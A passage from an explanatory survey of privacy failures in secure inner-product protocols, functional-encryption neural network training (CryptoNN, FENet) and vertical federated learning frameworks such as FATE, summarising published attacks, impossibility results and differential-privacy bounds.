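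Goethals and colleagues also offered a replacement based on homomorphic encryption, with a security proof. Alice encrypts her entries, and Bob computes the inner product on the ciphertexts and subtracts a random number before returning it, so each party has a random-looking share of the result. The secure protocol can send less data than the insecure ones. When Alice compares many lists with the same list of Bob's, packing several entries into each ciphertext reduces communication to about 16 times the size of the plain data for lists of 65,536 entries, compared with about 160 times for Du and Atallah's protocol.

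Lu and colleagues repeated the mistake of relying on random masks alone in SPOC, their 2013 framework for mobile healthcare emergencies. Its inner-product protocol used no cryptographic assumptions, and they claimed it had *information-theoretic* security, meaning that even an adversary with unlimited computing power would learn only the result. The protocol was much faster than homomorphic encryption. *A Comment on Privacy-Preserving Scalar Product Protocols as proposed in "SPOC"* (Schneider and Treiber, 2019) lists 18 later publications that used it for tasks such as medical pre-diagnosis, facial expression classification and speaker verification.

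In the original version, the second party's reply depends only on its own vector and on numbers the first party knows. The first party can guess a vector, compute the reply it would produce, and check whether the two replies match. A revised version from 2014 added random terms to the reply. But the first party gets the answer by dividing the reply by a large number, so the random terms must be small compared with that number for the answer to be correct, and terms that small do not hide the vector. When Schneider and Treiber tested the revision on vectors of 256 entries, they could tell two candidates apart with nearly 100% accuracy wherever the protocol worked correctly. Accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing, only at settings where the protocol began to give wrong results.

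This attack confirms a guess about the vector but does not read it directly. That can still be serious, since a first party who suspects a particular illness could check whether the patient has it. The designers had argued that the protocol was secure because nobody could reconstruct the input. Under the stricter simulation definition, a protocol fails if its messages let a party distinguish two inputs that give the same output.

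In another design, the masks hide the data from the other data owners but not from the party that created the masks. Du and Zhan's two-party protocol of 2002 uses a helper server that gives Alice and Bob random vectors. Alice adds hers to her data and sends Bob the sum. Bob does not know her random vector, so he learns nothing about her data, but the server could recover it by intercepting the sum and subtracting the vector. Daalen and colleagues extended the protocol to any number of parties in 2023. Liu, in *A Note on "Privacy Preserving n-Party Scalar Product Protocol"*, observes that the server takes part in the extended protocol and so receives the masked vectors without intercepting anything. A server that follows every step of the protocol can therefore recover each party's data by subtraction.

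Daalen and colleagues had discussed this risk and suggested requiring the server to be fully honest. Liu replies that the parties could then send such a server their data and let it compute the answer. Daalen and colleagues also suggested dividing the server's role among several servers, but these would need their own secure protocol to multiply their secret masks, which Liu considers harder than the original problem. The protocol also requires each of the *n* parties to run 2<sup>*n*−1</sup> − *n* smaller protocols, which is 502 for ten parties.

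The most recent case concerns private inference. In Slalom, a system by Tramèr and Boneh, a client adds a fresh random mask to its input and sends the sum to a server, which multiplies it by the model's weights. To remove the mask's effect, the client needs the product of the weights and the mask, which takes as much work to compute as the original multiplication. *Slalom at the Carnival*, by Bruhns and colleagues (2024), saves this work by having the server publish ℓ random vectors and the product of each with the weights. The client adds up a random selection of the vectors to make each mask, and adds up the matching products to remove it.

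*Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is not private. If the only public vector is (2, 9, 5), a client with the input (3, 1, 2) sends either the input itself or the masked version (5, 10, 7). The server can take the inner product of whatever it receives with (2, −1, 1) and (1, 2, −4). The results are 7 and −3 in either case, because both vectors have an inner product of zero with the mask. The server obtains the same two equations as in the first example, even though the client revealed no pre-activations.

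In general, the server can find *n* − ℓ independent vectors that cancel every possible mask. The method saves time only if ℓ is smaller than *n*, so an efficient version always leaks. With 4,000 entries and 200 public vectors, the server would learn 3,800 independent inner products of the client's input. No simulator could reproduce this without knowing the input. Merbaum and colleagues were presenting a competing system, but their argument is a few lines of easily checked algebra. Their own masks also come from public vectors, but they use more vectors than the input has entries, so no inner product cancels every mask. They rely on a standard cryptographic assumption that the masks look random.

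### What a correct answer still gives away

A better protocol can fix all of these faults, because the messages revealed something that the result did not, but it cannot fix a leak in the result itself. In what Goethals and colleagues call a probing attack, Alice enters a list with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else, so the inner product is exactly one of Bob's entries. Their protocol provably reveals nothing except the inner product, but any protocol that gives Alice the correct answer allows this attack. The only defence is to make Alice prove that her list is genuine, but what counts as genuine depends on the application, and such proofs are often very inefficient.

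Some intermediate results are unnecessary for the task as a whole. Companies looking for items that customers often buy together have to test many combinations, most of which may be rare. Vaidya and Clifton's method reveals the exact count for every combination it tests, including the rare ones. Goethals and colleagues recommend leaving each inner product in shares and using Yao's encrypted circuits to test only whether it exceeds the threshold. The companies then learn which combinations are frequent without seeing the counts, so they cannot use the counts as equations.

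### Why random masks are not enough

The failures of the mask-based protocols follow from a general result. In *Impossibility of unconditionally secure scalar products*, Pedersen and Savaş (2009) show that two parties without outside help cannot compute an inner product securely against an adversary with unlimited computing power. At least one party's privacy must depend on a problem being too hard for the other to solve.

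Schneider and Treiber explain the reason through oblivious transfer, the private choice between two bits described in the previous section. Suppose the sender enters its two bits as the vector (1, 0). A receiver who wants the first bit enters (1, 0), and one who wants the second enters (0, 1). The inner product is the chosen bit, which is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. If the protocol hides everything else, the sender does not learn which bit the receiver chose, and the receiver does not learn the other bit. Any private protocol for inner products can therefore be used for oblivious transfer, which is impossible without computational assumptions or special resources such as a noisy channel or trusted hardware.

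Fast symmetric cryptography, the kind used to encrypt files with a shared password, is very probably not enough either. Two parties can use oblivious transfer to agree on a secret key over a public line. Impagliazzo and Rudich showed in 1989 that a general method of building such key agreement from symmetric tools alone would prove that P ≠ NP, a major open problem in mathematics. There is therefore good reason to suspect a mistake in any two-party protocol described as computing private inner products at the speed of simple addition, even if no one has found the mistake yet.

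The result does not apply when the parties have outside help. Secret-sharing systems often multiply using random numbers prepared in advance, as in the example with α and β in the previous section, and a trusted helper could supply these numbers without any cryptographic assumption. The parties would then have to trust the helper not to see or share their masked data, a condition that Daalen and colleagues' server did not meet.

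### Differential privacy and its cost between two parties

*Differential privacy* limits what the result itself reveals, usually by adding random noise to it. A randomised computation is ε-differentially private if changing any one entry in the data multiplies the probability of every possible outcome by at most *e*<sup>ε</sup>. When ε is 0.1, this factor is about 1.105, so anyone who sees the outcome can learn very little about a single entry. A common relaxation allows an additional small probability δ. Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection.

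The amount of noise depends on how much one entry can change the result. For the inner product 2x₁ − x₂ + x₃ with entries from 0 to 9, changing the first entry can move the result by up to 18. The standard method adds noise with an average size of 18/ε, or 18 when ε is 1. That would obscure the value 7 in the example and the prediction based on it. Differential privacy works much better for statistics over many people, where each person contributes little to the total. If two lists contain only 1s and −1s, changing one entry changes their inner product by 2, regardless of length. With the same ε, a trusted server could release the inner product of two lists of a million entries with an average error of 2.

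Without a trusted server, the error is far greater. Each party sees the other's messages as well as the result, so its entire view has to be differentially private with respect to the other's data. *The Limits of Two-Party Differential Privacy* (McGregor, Mironov and colleagues, 2011) proved that any such protocol for honest-but-curious parties has an error of at least about √*n*/log *n* on lists of *n* bits. Later work raised this lower bound to about √*n*, or 1,000 for lists of a million entries, ignoring constants that depend on ε.

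The proof begins with two random lists of *n* bits. If the messages are differentially private, each bit remains somewhat unpredictable, even to someone who has read the messages and knows all the other bits in that list. McGregor and colleagues showed that the inner product of two such lists is spread almost evenly over a range of about √*n* values, so neither party can predict it closely. A party can come close to this limit simply by flipping each of its bits with a fixed probability before reporting it. Over a long list, most of the errors cancel out, leaving a total error of about √*n*.

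If the parties only need protection against adversaries with limited computing power, they can avoid this loss by replacing the trusted server with a secure protocol that computes the exact inner product and adds the noise before revealing the result. The error then no longer grows with the length of the lists. But the protocol requires oblivious transfer, and researchers have spent years trying to find out whether something weaker would be enough.

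*On the Complexity of Two-Party Differential Privacy* (Haitner, Mazor and colleagues, 2021) shows that any protocol with an error well below √*n* can be turned into a key agreement protocol, so achieving that error requires at least the cryptography needed for key agreement. Key agreement alone does not seem sufficient. *Separating Key Agreement and Computational Differential Privacy* (Arora, Chung and colleagues, 2023) proves that no general construction can use it as a building block to get the error below about √*n*/log *n*.

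*Mildly Accurate Computationally Differentially Private Inner Product Protocols Imply Oblivious Transfer* (Haitner, Mazor and colleagues, 2025) shows that any such protocol with error of at most about *n*<sup>1/6</sup> can be used to build oblivious transfer. For a million entries, that bound is about 10, ignoring constants. The parties can then use oblivious transfer to reduce the error to the level of a trusted server, so a moderately accurate protocol requires the same cryptography as a highly accurate one. It is still unknown whether protocols with errors between *n*<sup>1/6</sup> and √*n* also require oblivious transfer.

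## Reconstruction experiments on networks whose first layer is decrypted

CryptoNN and FENet are systems for training a neural network on encrypted data. In both, a cloud server decrypts the pre-activations of the first layer and knows that layer's weights, so every training record gives it a set of linear equations in the private input. Researchers have tested how much of the input the server can recover, first with models trained on similar data and later by solving the equations directly.

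### How CryptoNN and FENet work

*CryptoNN* (Xu, Joshi and Li, 2019) describes a group of clinics that want a model to help them read MRI scans and X-rays but lack the equipment and expertise to train one. A cloud company could train it, but privacy rules prevent the clinics from sharing their patients' unencrypted scans. Each clinic therefore converts a scan into a list of pixel values and encrypts the list with the inner-product scheme of Abdalla, Bourse and colleagues.

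At each training step, the server sends its current first-layer weights to a trusted authority, which returns a functional key for each neuron. With these keys, the server decrypts the inner product of each neuron's weights with the image, then runs the hidden layers in plaintext. Xu and colleagues argue that homomorphic encryption would not work here, because the server could not read its predictions to compare them with the correct labels.

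The clinics also encrypt the labels, using a second scheme that lets the server decrypt the difference between its prediction and the label. Since the server knows its own prediction, it could find the label by subtraction. To prevent this, Xu and colleagues have the clinics replace each label with a random number before encrypting it, but add no similar protection for the pixels.

They tested the system on MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels. After two passes through the training data, their encrypted version of LeNet-5, a classic image network, classified 95.49% of the test images correctly, compared with 95.48% for an ordinary LeNet-5. Training took 57 hours with encryption and 4 hours without it.

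Panzade and Takabi published FENet in 2023, mainly to reduce training time. They had presented the design a year earlier in a conference poster, *Poster: Privacy-preserving Neural Network with Functional Encryption*. In that version, training took 2 hours and accuracy was 93.14%. A second variant took 26 hours. It used *function-hiding* encryption, in which a key does not reveal the weights it was made for. Panzade, Takabi and Cai (2023), in *Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning Using Functional Encryption*, describe function-hiding encryption as more secure than the ordinary kind. But FENet's server already has the weights in plaintext, so hiding them in the key does not protect the images.

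### What the designers claimed

In a table comparing privacy-preserving systems, Xu and colleagues give CryptoNN the same strong privacy rating as systems based on homomorphic encryption, but the security proofs they rely on don't cover what the decrypted results reveal. Their own theorem shows only that someone without a functional key cannot break the scheme they use for labels. For the pixels, they rely on the existing proof for the inner-product scheme.

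They discuss that question only informally. They concede that the first layer's output may help the server infer "partial information", but say that an inner product cannot directly reveal the numbers that went into it. This is true of a single inner product, but the server receives one for every neuron in the layer, all computed from the same image.

Xu and colleagues also set aside two earlier studies by assuming that the server is not an "active attacker" who collects plaintext examples resembling the encrypted data. But an honest-but-curious server could also collect such examples, because it can download public X-rays or handwritten digits without breaking the protocol. According to *Functional Encryption in Secure Neural Network Training* (Ioniță and Ioniță, 2025), the FENet paper likewise treats attacks that rely on large data collections as out of scope.

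### Earlier warnings from trained models

The earlier studies came from a French group that had built a similar system for running a trained model rather than training one. In *Privacy Preserving Data Classification using Inner-product Functional Encryption*, Ligier, Carpov and colleagues described a server that decrypts 10, 20 or 30 inner products of each MNIST image and passes them to a second classifier. Going from 10 inner products to 30 reduced the error rate from 7.32% to 4.36%, but also gave the server three times as many equations about each image.

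Ligier and colleagues warned that a secure encryption scheme does not make the whole protocol secure. They encrypted a list of 16 entries, each 0 or 1, and decrypted only its inner products with four sets of random weights. They then recovered the whole list in a few seconds by trying every possibility.

This approach would not work for the digits, because there are far too many possible images. Ligier and colleagues also found some evidence that the inner products might not identify a person's handwriting. From a picture of a thick four and one of a thin four, they constructed an image that looked much like the thick one but had exactly the same inner products as the thin one. They did not establish whether this can be done for every image.

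Even when many images fit the equations, a server may still tell which are likely. If it has a collection of similar images, it can compute the inner products for each one and train an *inversion model* to predict an image from its inner products. Ligier, Carpov and colleagues (2017), in *Information Leakage Analysis of Inner-Product Functional Encryption Based Data Classification*, tried this with neural networks and with principal component analysis, a statistical method for summarising correlated data. Ioniță and Ioniță note that they treated each class of image separately and so had to train a new network for every class.

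Carpov, Fontaine and colleagues (2020) measured the leakage more systematically in *Illuminating the Dark or how to recover what should not be seen*. Their server decrypted 1 to 10 values per record, which were either linear or quadratic functions of the input. To isolate the effect of these values, they compared an inversion network that received them with one that received only the predicted class.

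With one decrypted value, the server could reconstruct little more than the average image of the predicted digit. With 10, the reconstructions showed individual strokes and the writer's style. At five values, the network that knew only the digit had an average squared error 1.11 to 1.5 times that of the network given the decrypted values, depending on the digit. The difference is fairly modest, but a better inversion network might recover more, so the experiment gives a lower limit on the leakage. The number of decrypted values mattered more than whether they were linear or quadratic.

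Carpov and colleagues also used census records of about 50,000 people to train a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They then tested whether a separate network could infer each person's sex and race from the decrypted values. With 6 to 10 values, it could identify someone as male with very high confidence. The results for race are less reliable, because some groups made up only a few per cent of the data.

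Carpov and colleagues posted a first version of this study in October 2018, about six months before CryptoNN appeared. It is one of the two studies that Xu and colleagues cited and set aside.

Ryffel, Dufour-Sans and colleagues (2019), in *Partially Encrypted Machine Learning using Functional Encryption*, tried to remove the leak through training. They generated 60,000 images of digits in two fonts and treated the font as private. Their server decrypted the values of 10 quadratic functions of each image to classify the digit. A second network learned to identify the font from those 10 values with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy rose to 96.9% when all the images showed the same digit.

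Reducing the number of decrypted values from 10 to 4 lowered the font accuracy to 76.4%. Ryffel and colleagues next trained the encrypted part of the network against a simulated adversary, rewarding it when the digit classifier was accurate and penalising it when the font classifier was. They then tried ten other types of model on the font task, with the digit fixed. None exceeded 58.9% accuracy, while the main network still classified more than 97.7% of digits correctly.

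This protection has little downside when the designers know exactly what they want to hide, but they have to choose the private attribute in advance. Ryffel and colleagues leave open how to protect every feature except the intended output. Carpov and colleagues argue that their method could still reconstruct whole images from this system because the system decrypts so many values, but they did not test this.

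### Recovery from a single record

Ioniță and Ioniță showed that a server can reconstruct an input without a collection of similar images. In CryptoNN and FENet, the server knows the first-layer weights and the exact inner products. If the layer gives as many independent equations as the input has entries, the server can recover the whole input from a single encrypted record by Gaussian elimination.

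Reconstruction is harder when the first layer has fewer neurons than inputs, because many images then satisfy the equations. Ioniță and Ioniță tested this case on greyscale versions of images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels, or 1,024 unknowns, and they tried first layers of between 350 and 1,000 neurons. They used linear programming, which finds numbers that satisfy a set of linear equations and inequalities, to pick an image with pixel values in the valid range.

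With 500 neurons, the outline of a frog was visible but blurred and noisy. The picture became clearer with 750 and 900 neurons but was accurate only with about 1,000, when there were nearly as many equations as pixels.

They improved the results by using the fact that neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values. Requiring a pixel to equal the average of its four neighbours did not help, but requiring it to be close to that average did. The table shows the mean squared error (the average squared difference between the original and recovered pixels) when they applied this condition to different shares of the pixels.

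| Neurons in first layer | No smoothness condition | 1/16 of pixels | 1/9 of pixels | 1/4 of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 0.0347 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.016 |
| 500 | 0.0265 | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.011 |
| 750 | not stated | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.010 |

They also tried applying the condition to half the pixels. Their best results were 0.0157 with 350 neurons and 0.0063 with 500. Assuming that brightness runs from 0 to 1, the typical pixel error fell from about 19% of the range to 13% with 350 neurons, and from 16% to 8% with 500. Because real images also contain sharp edges, too many conditions could make the result worse, as the row for 750 neurons shows. Each recovery took between 80 and 400 milliseconds on an average computer.

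Ioniță and Ioniță do not say how many images these errors are based on, so the exact figures may not hold for other photographs. The overall pattern is expected from the algebra, since 350 neurons leave at least 674 of the 1,024 dimensions undetermined.

Smoothness should also help with sound recordings, sensor readings and maps of elevation or pollution, where neighbouring values tend to be similar. It would not help with text or categories such as a patient's diagnosis, because one entry does little to predict the next. Such data are still not safe, because elimination works on any data if the layer is wide enough. A few inner products may also be enough to identify yes-or-no entries, as in the example by Ligier and colleagues.

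### Convolutional layers and predictions

Image networks usually start with a convolutional layer, which moves small grids of weights called filters across the image and computes an inner product at each position. The results from one filter form a *channel*, which may have as many values as the image has pixels. A layer with several filters can therefore produce many more equations than unknowns, even though it has few weights.

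In LeNet-5, the network that Xu and colleagues used to demonstrate CryptoNN, the first layer has six channels of 28 × 28 values, which gives 4,704 equations for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. When Ioniță and Ioniță tested their method on CryptoNN with this network, they recovered the encrypted images completely. CryptoNN rounds its weights to about two decimal places before encryption, but this does not protect the images because the server also knows the rounded weights.

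Ioniță and Ioniță also tested ResNet-56, a deeper network whose first layer has 16 channels. A colour image from CIFAR-10 has three colour values for each of its 1,024 pixels, or 3,072 unknowns, and each channel supplies 1,024 equations, so three channels were enough to recover the whole image. The mean squared error was around 10<sup>−29</sup>, which is rounding error in the computer's arithmetic. A well-known attack that works from gradients had an error of about 10<sup>−3</sup>. A single channel recovered the centre of the image well but the edges less accurately.

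The same exposure exists when clients use the finished model, because the server still decrypts the first layer's output for each new input. Xu and colleagues let clients choose between functional and homomorphic encryption at this stage. Functional encryption can let the server recover the client's input, although Xu and colleagues say that the two options differ only in whether the server learns the prediction.

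A narrow first layer may protect the data only temporarily, because equations accumulate during training. CryptoNN encrypts each record only once, so the server can combine equations from different passes. A layer of 300 neurons gives 300 equations about an MNIST image in one pass and up to 900 after three, which is more than the image's 784 pixels. Ioniță and Ioniță describe this risk but did not test it. They suggest that clients could shuffle and re-encrypt the records between passes, so that the server would first have to work out which equations belong to the same image.

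### Hiding the weights from the server

Because the attack needs both the inner products and the weights, Ioniță and Ioniță propose two ways to hide the weights from the server. In one, the client creates the first-layer weights and uses function-hiding encryption to encrypt them along with its data. The server decrypts the inner products without learning the weights and continues training as before. It then sends the client the desired change in each pre-activation, and the client updates the weights, encrypts them again and sends them back.

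This requires the client to take part in every training step, and function-hiding encryption is slow because it relies on computationally heavy operations called pairings. Ioniță and Ioniță did not implement this version. FENet's function-hiding variant took 13 times as long to train as its ordinary one, which gives a rough idea of the slowdown.

Their other remedy uses no encryption during training. The client computes the first layer, sends the pre-activations to the server in plaintext, and updates the weights when the server replies. This is very similar to *split learning*, an existing method in which a client runs the first layers of a network and a server runs the rest. Most of the following figures for MNIST are from a comparison by Ioniță and Ioniță.

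| Method | Training time | Passes through the data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no protection | 6.8 seconds | 2 | 96.22% |
| First layer at the client, 10 records at a time | 5 minutes | 10 | 96.7% |
| FENet, ordinary functional encryption | 2 hours | 2 | 94.87% |
| FENet, function-hiding encryption | 26 hours | 2 | 94.5% |
| SecureNN (secure multi-party computation) | 30 hours | not stated | 99.15% |
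| CryptoNN | 57 hours | 2 | 95.49% |
| Glyph (homomorphic encryption) | 8 days | not stated | 98.6% |

The times come from different computers and different networks, so only large differences are meaningful. A method without encryption is unsurprisingly faster than CryptoNN, but the client's share of the work matters more than the difference in speed. The network in this test had 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 300 neurons and 10 possible outputs, so about 99% of its weights were in the layer that the client had to compute and update. The client's share would be much smaller in a deep network, but the clinics in the CryptoNN example wanted to outsource training because they lacked the resources to do it themselves.

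After training, clients can send encrypted inputs and the server can compute predictions without further help. Ioniță and Ioniță say in one place that this stage uses the ordinary inner-product scheme and in another that it uses the function-hiding scheme. Only the function-hiding scheme would keep the weights secret. Ligier and colleagues point out that anyone who decrypts with a key in the ordinary scheme must know the list of numbers it belongs to, and here those numbers are the weights.

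### Whether hidden weights are enough

Ioniță and Ioniță defend their remedies by counting unknowns. For one record with *n* entries and a first layer of *m* neurons, the server sees *m* numbers that depend on *n* unknown entries and *nm* unknown weights. In the MNIST test, that is 300 numbers for 235,984 unknowns. If the client processes *b* records with the same weights, the server sees *bm* numbers for *bn* + *nm* unknowns. The equations are also harder to solve, because each now multiplies unknown entries by unknown weights.

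A better argument for the remedy than this count is that the inner products alone can't determine the inputs, however many records the server sees. Doubling every input and halving every weight leaves all the inner products unchanged, and many other paired changes have the same effect. Hiding the weights also stops the server from training an inversion model the way Carpov and colleagues did, because it can no longer compute the pre-activations for its own images.

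However, a server usually knows more than the inner products. It may know that the inputs are photographs or handwritten digits, which rules out most of the alternatives, just as smoothness did when there were too few equations. It also sees how the pre-activations change during training. Counting unknowns accounts for neither, and Ioniță and Ioniță give no simulation proof or experiment to support their claim.

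Research on split learning gives a reason to doubt Ioniță and Ioniță's remedy. In *UnSplit* (2022), Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek studied an honest-but-curious server that knows the architecture of the client's layers but not their weights. The server adjusts its guesses of both the inputs and the weights until they reproduce the values the client sent. In experiments on standard image collections, it recovered recognisable inputs and built a working substitute for the client's part of the network. Ioniță and Ioniță did not test their remedy against this kind of attack.

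## Analyses of vertical federated learning frameworks

Companies that train a model through vertical federated learning usually encrypt the partial results they exchange, but each company has to see its own gradient in plaintext to update its weights. Researchers have shown that this gradient can reveal a partner's labels and, under stricter conditions, its features. Several of them tested FATE, an open-source framework from the Chinese bank WeBank. They split the features of public datasets between two simulated companies, so their results don't show what any real company has learned from a partner.

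### One training step

Suppose a bank and a shop want to predict which of their shared customers will default on a loan. The bank holds the labels (1 for a default, 0 otherwise) and some features, such as income. The shop holds only features, such as purchases. They train a logistic regression model, which computes a score *z*, the inner product of a customer's features and the model's weights, and converts it to a probability with the sigmoid function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>). Each company keeps the weights for its own features, so each can compute its part of the inner product.

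The companies repeat four steps for each batch of customers:

1. Each company computes its partial inner product for every customer in the batch.
2. They combine the parts and the labels to get an encrypted residual for each customer. The encryption only allows addition and multiplication by known numbers, so the protocol usually replaces σ(*z*) with 1/2 + *z*/4, which is close to it when *z* is near zero.
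3. Each company multiplies the encrypted residuals by its own features and adds up the results, which gives its encrypted gradient.
4. Whoever holds the key decrypts the gradient, and the company uses it to adjust its weights.

The versions differ mainly in who holds the key. *Practical Privacy Attacks on Vertical Federated Learning* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) and *Privacy Threats Analysis to Secure Federated Learning* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2021) describe the version in FATE, where a coordinator holds the only private key and decrypts both gradients. *Residue-based Label Protection Mechanisms in Vertical Logistic Regression* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studies a published protocol with no coordinator, in which the company with the labels holds the key.

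*Is Vertical Logistic Regression Privacy-Preserving?* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) covers a class of open-source frameworks by assuming only that each company learns its own gradient. It also describes a typical protocol in which each company has its own key. A company adds a random mask to its encrypted gradient before its partner decrypts it, so the partner never sees the unmasked gradient.

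| Who holds the key | What the bank sees | What the shop sees | What the coordinator sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Its own gradient | Its own gradient | Both gradients |
| Each company | Its own gradient | Its own gradient | No coordinator |
| Bank only | Its own gradient, all residuals and the shop's partial inner products | Its own gradient | No coordinator |

### Labels from residuals

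The shop's gradient gives it one equation for each of its features, with the residuals as the unknowns. Suppose all the weights start at zero, so every predicted probability is 0.5. A customer who defaulted then has a residual of −0.5, and one who repaid has a residual of 0.5. The batch contains two customers, and the shop's two features are (2, 1) for the first and (1, 3) for the second. Leaving out the division by the batch size, the shop receives the gradient (−0.5, 1). It therefore knows that

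2r₁ + r₂ = −0.5 and r₁ + 3r₂ = 1.

The only solution is r₁ = −0.5 and r₂ = 0.5, so the shop learns that the first customer defaulted and the second did not.

The shop can find every residual if it has at least as many independent features as customers in the batch. Tan and colleagues point out that this condition is common in practice, since many companies have thousands of features and prefer small batches because training converges faster. A probability from the sigmoid function lies between 0 and 1, so the sign of each residual gives the label. The shop does not decrypt anything or depart from the protocol. Tan and colleagues report no recovery rate for this attack, but it follows from the algebra that the shop can recover every label in the batch when the condition holds.

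The sign is less reliable if the protocol uses 1/2 + *z*/4, because this exceeds 1 when *z* is above 2 and is negative when *z* is below −2. Hu and colleagues proved that the signs are still correct early in training, for about log 2 / log(1 + η/4) steps, if the weights start at zero and each customer's feature vector has length at most 1. Here η is the learning rate (the size of each adjustment), and a rate of 0.01 gives about 277 steps. The shop only needs to read each label once, so one pass through the data is enough. The argument also works with more than two companies.

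Hu and colleagues tested the sign rule on two tasks, telling handwritten zeros from ones and predicting defaults among 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan. On the digit task, the signs matched every label for ten passes longer when weights started at zero than when they were set by a common random scheme. On the credit data, random starting weights made some labels unreadable from the beginning but also slowed training. Hu and colleagues think the slower training helps explain why most frameworks start at zero.

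These experiments checked only whether the signs of the residuals matched the labels, not whether a company could obtain the residuals. The batches had 256 customers, and the credit data has 23 features, split about evenly. A company with 12 features would have had 12 equations for 256 residuals, so it could not have carried out the whole attack.

### Features from partial inner products

The bank can solve the same kind of equations using its own gradient. If it has enough features to find the residuals, it can remove its own partial inner products and the labels from them, which leaves the shop's partial inner product for each customer. In the version where the bank holds the only key, it sees these numbers without solving any equations.

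If the shop has just one feature, the bank can recover its values from these numbers. Each partial inner product is then the customer's value multiplied by the same unknown weight, so dividing one customer's number by another's gives the ratio of their values. Hu and colleagues showed that the bank can link the ratios from different batches over several passes, then use the changes in the weight to find the exact values, though it cannot tell whether all the signs are reversed. For a dataset of 50 batches, this takes at most six passes with high probability.

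With two or more features, the bank cannot recover the shop's data from the training messages alone. Rotating the shop's data and starting weights by the same angle would leave every partial inner product and every later update unchanged, so infinitely many datasets produce the same messages.

Li and colleagues measured how much information the bank would need to rule out these rotations. They showed that the changes in the partial inner products between training steps on the same batch reveal the inner product of every pair of the shop's records. These form the Gram matrix, which the function-party also receives in *ESCAPED*. If the shop has *n* features, the bank must already know *n*(*n* − 1)/2 of the shop's values to recover the rest. If it also knows the shop's weights, it needs only (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/2, which is zero for two features and 10 for six.

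In Li and colleagues' attack, the bank sent the trained model a series of test customers whose features it had chosen. FATE returned the shop's partial inner products for these customers unencrypted, so the bank could solve for the weights. Li and colleagues then tested the attack on single batches in FATE.

| Dataset and model | Attacker's features | Victim's features | Records | Share of victim's values the attacker must already know |
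|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor temperature, linear | 9 | 2 | 9 | 0% |
| Breast cancer, logistic | 27 | 3 | 27 | 1.2% |
| Breast cancer, logistic | 20 | 10 | 20 | 18% |
| Residential building, linear | 72 | 35 | 67 | 23.9% |
| Residential building, linear | 55 | 52 | 55 | 44.6% |

In each case the attacker recovered all the remaining values, with an average error well below 1%. But when both companies have many features, the attacker needs to know a large part of the victim's data in advance, and the known values must be spread across the records in a particular pattern. A bank might know a few of the shop's values for some customers, but it seems unlikely to know almost half of the shop's values.

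Li and colleagues call their attacker honest-but-curious, which is debatable. When the batch was too large, they let the attacker add made-up features filled with small random numbers. This gave the attacker more equations and barely affected the model. The formal definition allows this because an honest-but-curious party may choose its own input, but a partner would hardly consider it honest. The test customers raise a similar problem because the bank has to supply values for the shop's features. The bank could not choose those values if the shop looked up its own records for each customer.

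### A coordinator that shares its key

The attack becomes much easier if the bank can use the coordinator's key. In the version that Weng and colleagues analysed, the bank stores the encrypted partial inner products and the coordinator decrypts them. The coordinator also knows the shop's gradients, so it can work out how the shop's weights changed between passes. The change in a customer's partial inner product is the inner product of the weight change with that customer's features. Each pass therefore gives one equation in which the weight change is known and the customer's features, held by the shop, are the unknowns.

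Weng and colleagues ran FATE's standard logistic regression for 100 passes on three datasets and measured the rank of these equations. On the Taiwanese credit data (10 features at the shop) and a dataset of vehicle outlines (9 features), the equations had full rank for batches smaller than 500, so the bank could recover all of the shop's training data. On a breast cancer dataset with 20 features at the shop, the attack failed at every setting they tried, which they suspect is because the dataset has many features but few records. A higher learning rate helped the attacker, probably because very small steps produce nearly identical equations.

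Neither party departs from the protocol during training, so the two still count as a single honest-but-curious adversary. But the protocol was only meant to be secure if the coordinator keeps its key private. Weng and colleagues argue that this assumption is unrealistic, since one of the participants often runs the coordinator for convenience. For example, a financial company that partners with an online retailer might run the coordinator, which would give the company both views without colluding with anyone.

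Li and colleagues also tested collusion with the coordinator and recovered all of the victim's data in every case, with relative errors below 10<sup>−10</sup>. Unlike their attack without the key, this one required no prior knowledge of the victim's values.

### Boosted trees

XGBoost is a popular method that builds many decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. FATE includes SecureBoost, a version of XGBoost for vertical federated learning. In SecureBoost, the bank computes two numbers for each customer that describe the model's current error, encrypts them and sends them to the shop. For each of its features, the shop sorts customers into bins, such as ranges of monthly spending, and adds up the encrypted numbers in each bin. The bank decrypts the totals and chooses the split that most improves the tree.

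An honest-but-curious bank sees the total for every bin and which customers go to each side of a chosen split, but it does not know which feature the shop used. The bin totals do not directly show who is in each bin, because many groups of customers could have similar totals.

Weng and colleagues reduced this ambiguity by having the bank hide a code in each customer's number. FATE pads a 64-bit number with 960 zeros before encrypting it, and the bank replaces these zeros with the code. When the shop adds up the numbers in a bin, it also adds up the codes, and the bank can often tell from their sum which customers are in the bin.

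With the smallest set of codes, the bank placed 1,860 customers (about 8% of the training records) in the correct bins for all ten of the shop's features. Codes for many more customers were harder to separate, and with the largest sets the success rate fell to between 5% and 27%, depending on the feature. The bank learned only the order of the bins, but after seeing the full records of 10 customers, it could train its own model with the same accuracy as the joint one, 81.23%.

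The protocol requires the bank to send error values, so putting codes in the unused digits departs from it. Weng and colleagues classify this attacker as semi-honest because the codes do not disrupt training, but the attack is better described as active, and the shop would find it difficult to detect.

Li and colleagues attacked SecureBoost by querying the trained model. Their attacker submits made-up customers whose values for one of the victim's features differ slightly, and watches where the prediction changes. Repeating this over smaller and smaller ranges reveals the threshold at each of the victim's splits. The attacker already knows which path each training customer took through the trees, so it learns the range in which each customer's value lies. Finding 102 thresholds on the vehicle data took 306 queries and more than five hours. Like the attack on regression, this one works only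 if the system lets one company supply values for its partner's features.

### Yes-or-no features in neural networks

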